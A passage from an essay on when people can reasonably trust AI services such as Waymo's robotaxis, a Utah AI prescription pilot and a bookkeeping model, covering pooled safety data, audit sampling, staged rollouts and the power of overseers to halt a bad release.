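The best reasons to trust Waymo and the Utah pilot come from pooled or outside evidence. A passenger learns almost nothing about the risk of injury from her own uneventful trips, and a patient may receive only one prescription. A chatbot user relies more on her own experience, because the vendor holds much of the pooled evidence about ordinary errors.

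Pooled evidence is useful only if people would notice a change in it. Suppose a software update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as the average human driver. Over the next 10 million miles, they would have about 38 injury crashes instead of 7. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so its staff could see the change within weeks. But the published comparison combines all software versions, so the reported reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 79%. Researchers could isolate the recent crashes by comparing successive releases of the data. A passenger who looked only at the main figure would have little reason to trust the cars less unless she heard about the decline in safety in the news.

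In Utah, the response to a rise in errors would depend on the weekly sample. If the error rate rose to 5%, a physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week and caught every error in them would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. Patients might never hear about the increase. Their trust may also rest partly on a misunderstanding, because news reports said Utah had approved the system, but under the agreement the state does not endorse Nolla's use of AI.

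Passengers or patients who keep trusting a service when they shouldn't can still be safe if someone else can stop it. Waymo's safety board, for example, can restrict a bad release while passengers are still happy with it. This protection may be more dependable than users' own vigilance, provided that the people who can stop the service are willing to do so.

The bookkeeper's vendor could similarly announce that a new model must get fewer than 0.5% of payments wrong, then give the model to a random 1% of its customers while everyone else keeps the old one. Auditors would trace a random sample of the new model's payments back to their invoices. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need 600 payments without an error to show with 95% confidence that the model met the target, or about 950 with one error. Foreign payments and tax entries would need separate samples. If the vendor published the results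 and kept the old model available, the bookkeeper would have a reason to trust the new model before using it, and she could switch back if it failed at her firm.
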